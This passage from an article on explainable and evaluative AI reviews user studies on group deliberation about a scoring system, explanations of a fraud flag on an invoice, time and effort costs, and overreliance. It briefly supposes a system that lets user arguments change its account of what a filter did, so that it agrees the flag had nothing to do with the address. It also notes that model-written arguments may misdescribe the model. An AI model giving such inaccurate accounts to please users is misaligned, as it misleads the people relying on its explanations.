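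A changed mind does not always reflect a better argument, either. In one group, a participant who had favoured the system read its weights and objected that it preferred men and counted caring duties only against women. All three members who had voted yes then switched to no. In another group, three of the four members switched to yes after one called such systems inevitable, and one of them said outright that he or she only wanted an overall solution. A third group rejected the system although three of its five members still favoured it in their individual votes.

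The two groups made up mainly of job-seekers had the most trouble with the explanations, although they had the most at stake. Some members gave up on the cards, and one compared the language to letters from a court. Schmude and colleagues recommend combining individual work, which suits technical details, with discussion, which brings out the consequences for different people. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much the cards improved the discussions.

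### Explaining the flag and deciding about the invoice

Miller points out that a person using a decision aid reasons about two questions at once: why the system produced its output, and what is true of the case, such as which disease a patient has. Most explainable AI addresses the first question, while evaluative AI addresses the second.

A good exchange about the supplier's invoice would do both. Abduction, checked by tests, shows that the new address caused the flag. The recipient still has to decide whether to pay, so the system lists the new address as evidence for fraud and the usual bank account as evidence against. If the recipient then wonders why a genuine supplier would change its address, answering requires abduction again.

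If the supplier confirms the new address, the recipient should probably pay, but the explanation of the flag stays the same. The recipient's arguments can properly change the advice about paying, but only a test of the filter should change the account of what it did. A system that let arguments change both could end up agreeing that the address had nothing to do with the flag. The dialogues for weighted abduction carry the same risk.

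### Is the effort worth it?

Deliberation takes time, though how much depends on the design. In the admissions study, the median decision took 236 seconds with discussion, 33 with an ordinary explanation and 23 without AI. In the income study, opening the evidence added about ten seconds to each estimate. Le and colleagues found no significant difference in time. Miller suggests reserving evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes. A company could offer the full exchange for large invoices and a one-sentence warning for everything else.

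Miller also expected a heavier mental load, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that people may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. Neither Kornowicz nor Ma and colleagues found a significant increase in the mental effort people reported. But people who deliberated about admissions were less satisfied than those who worked alone, and trusted the AI less than those who saw an ordinary explanation (4.5 against 5.5 out of 7). The AI was wrong half the time, so less trust was appropriate. In the meal study, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so developers who choose a design by user ratings might well choose the wrong one.

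A harder problem is that many people don't make the effort to deliberate. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 whether they would rather consult a friend who gives them answers or one who gives them evidence about their own ideas, only three chose the friend who gives answers. But only 63% of Kornowicz's participants opened the evidence in every round, even though they earned a bonus for accurate estimates. Many people also ignored concepts they could edit.

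Forcing people to engage may mostly help those who enjoy effortful thinking. When the meal task also required choosing the best replacement ingredient, forcing raised the rate at which these people answered correctly when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. For everyone else, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Both groups gained about equally on the easier task of finding the ingredient to remove, so the evidence that forcing helps one group more is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

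People who do engage can still be misled. For one house in the price study, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and every participant who saw the full evidence in a follow-up experiment chose it. The price was actually high. The evidence described the model accurately, but the model was wrong. Arguments written by a language model may also misdescribe the model they are meant to explain. Ma and colleagues reduced this risk by making the chatbot draw its replies from figures computed from the admissions model and its training data. Users must still judge whether an argument that describes the model accurately is a good one.

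Making the AI's answer easier to check may work better than demanding more thought from users. *AI Watchdog* also reports that, across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. For the suspicious invoice, this suggests putting the supplier's telephone number from an old invoice next to the warning.
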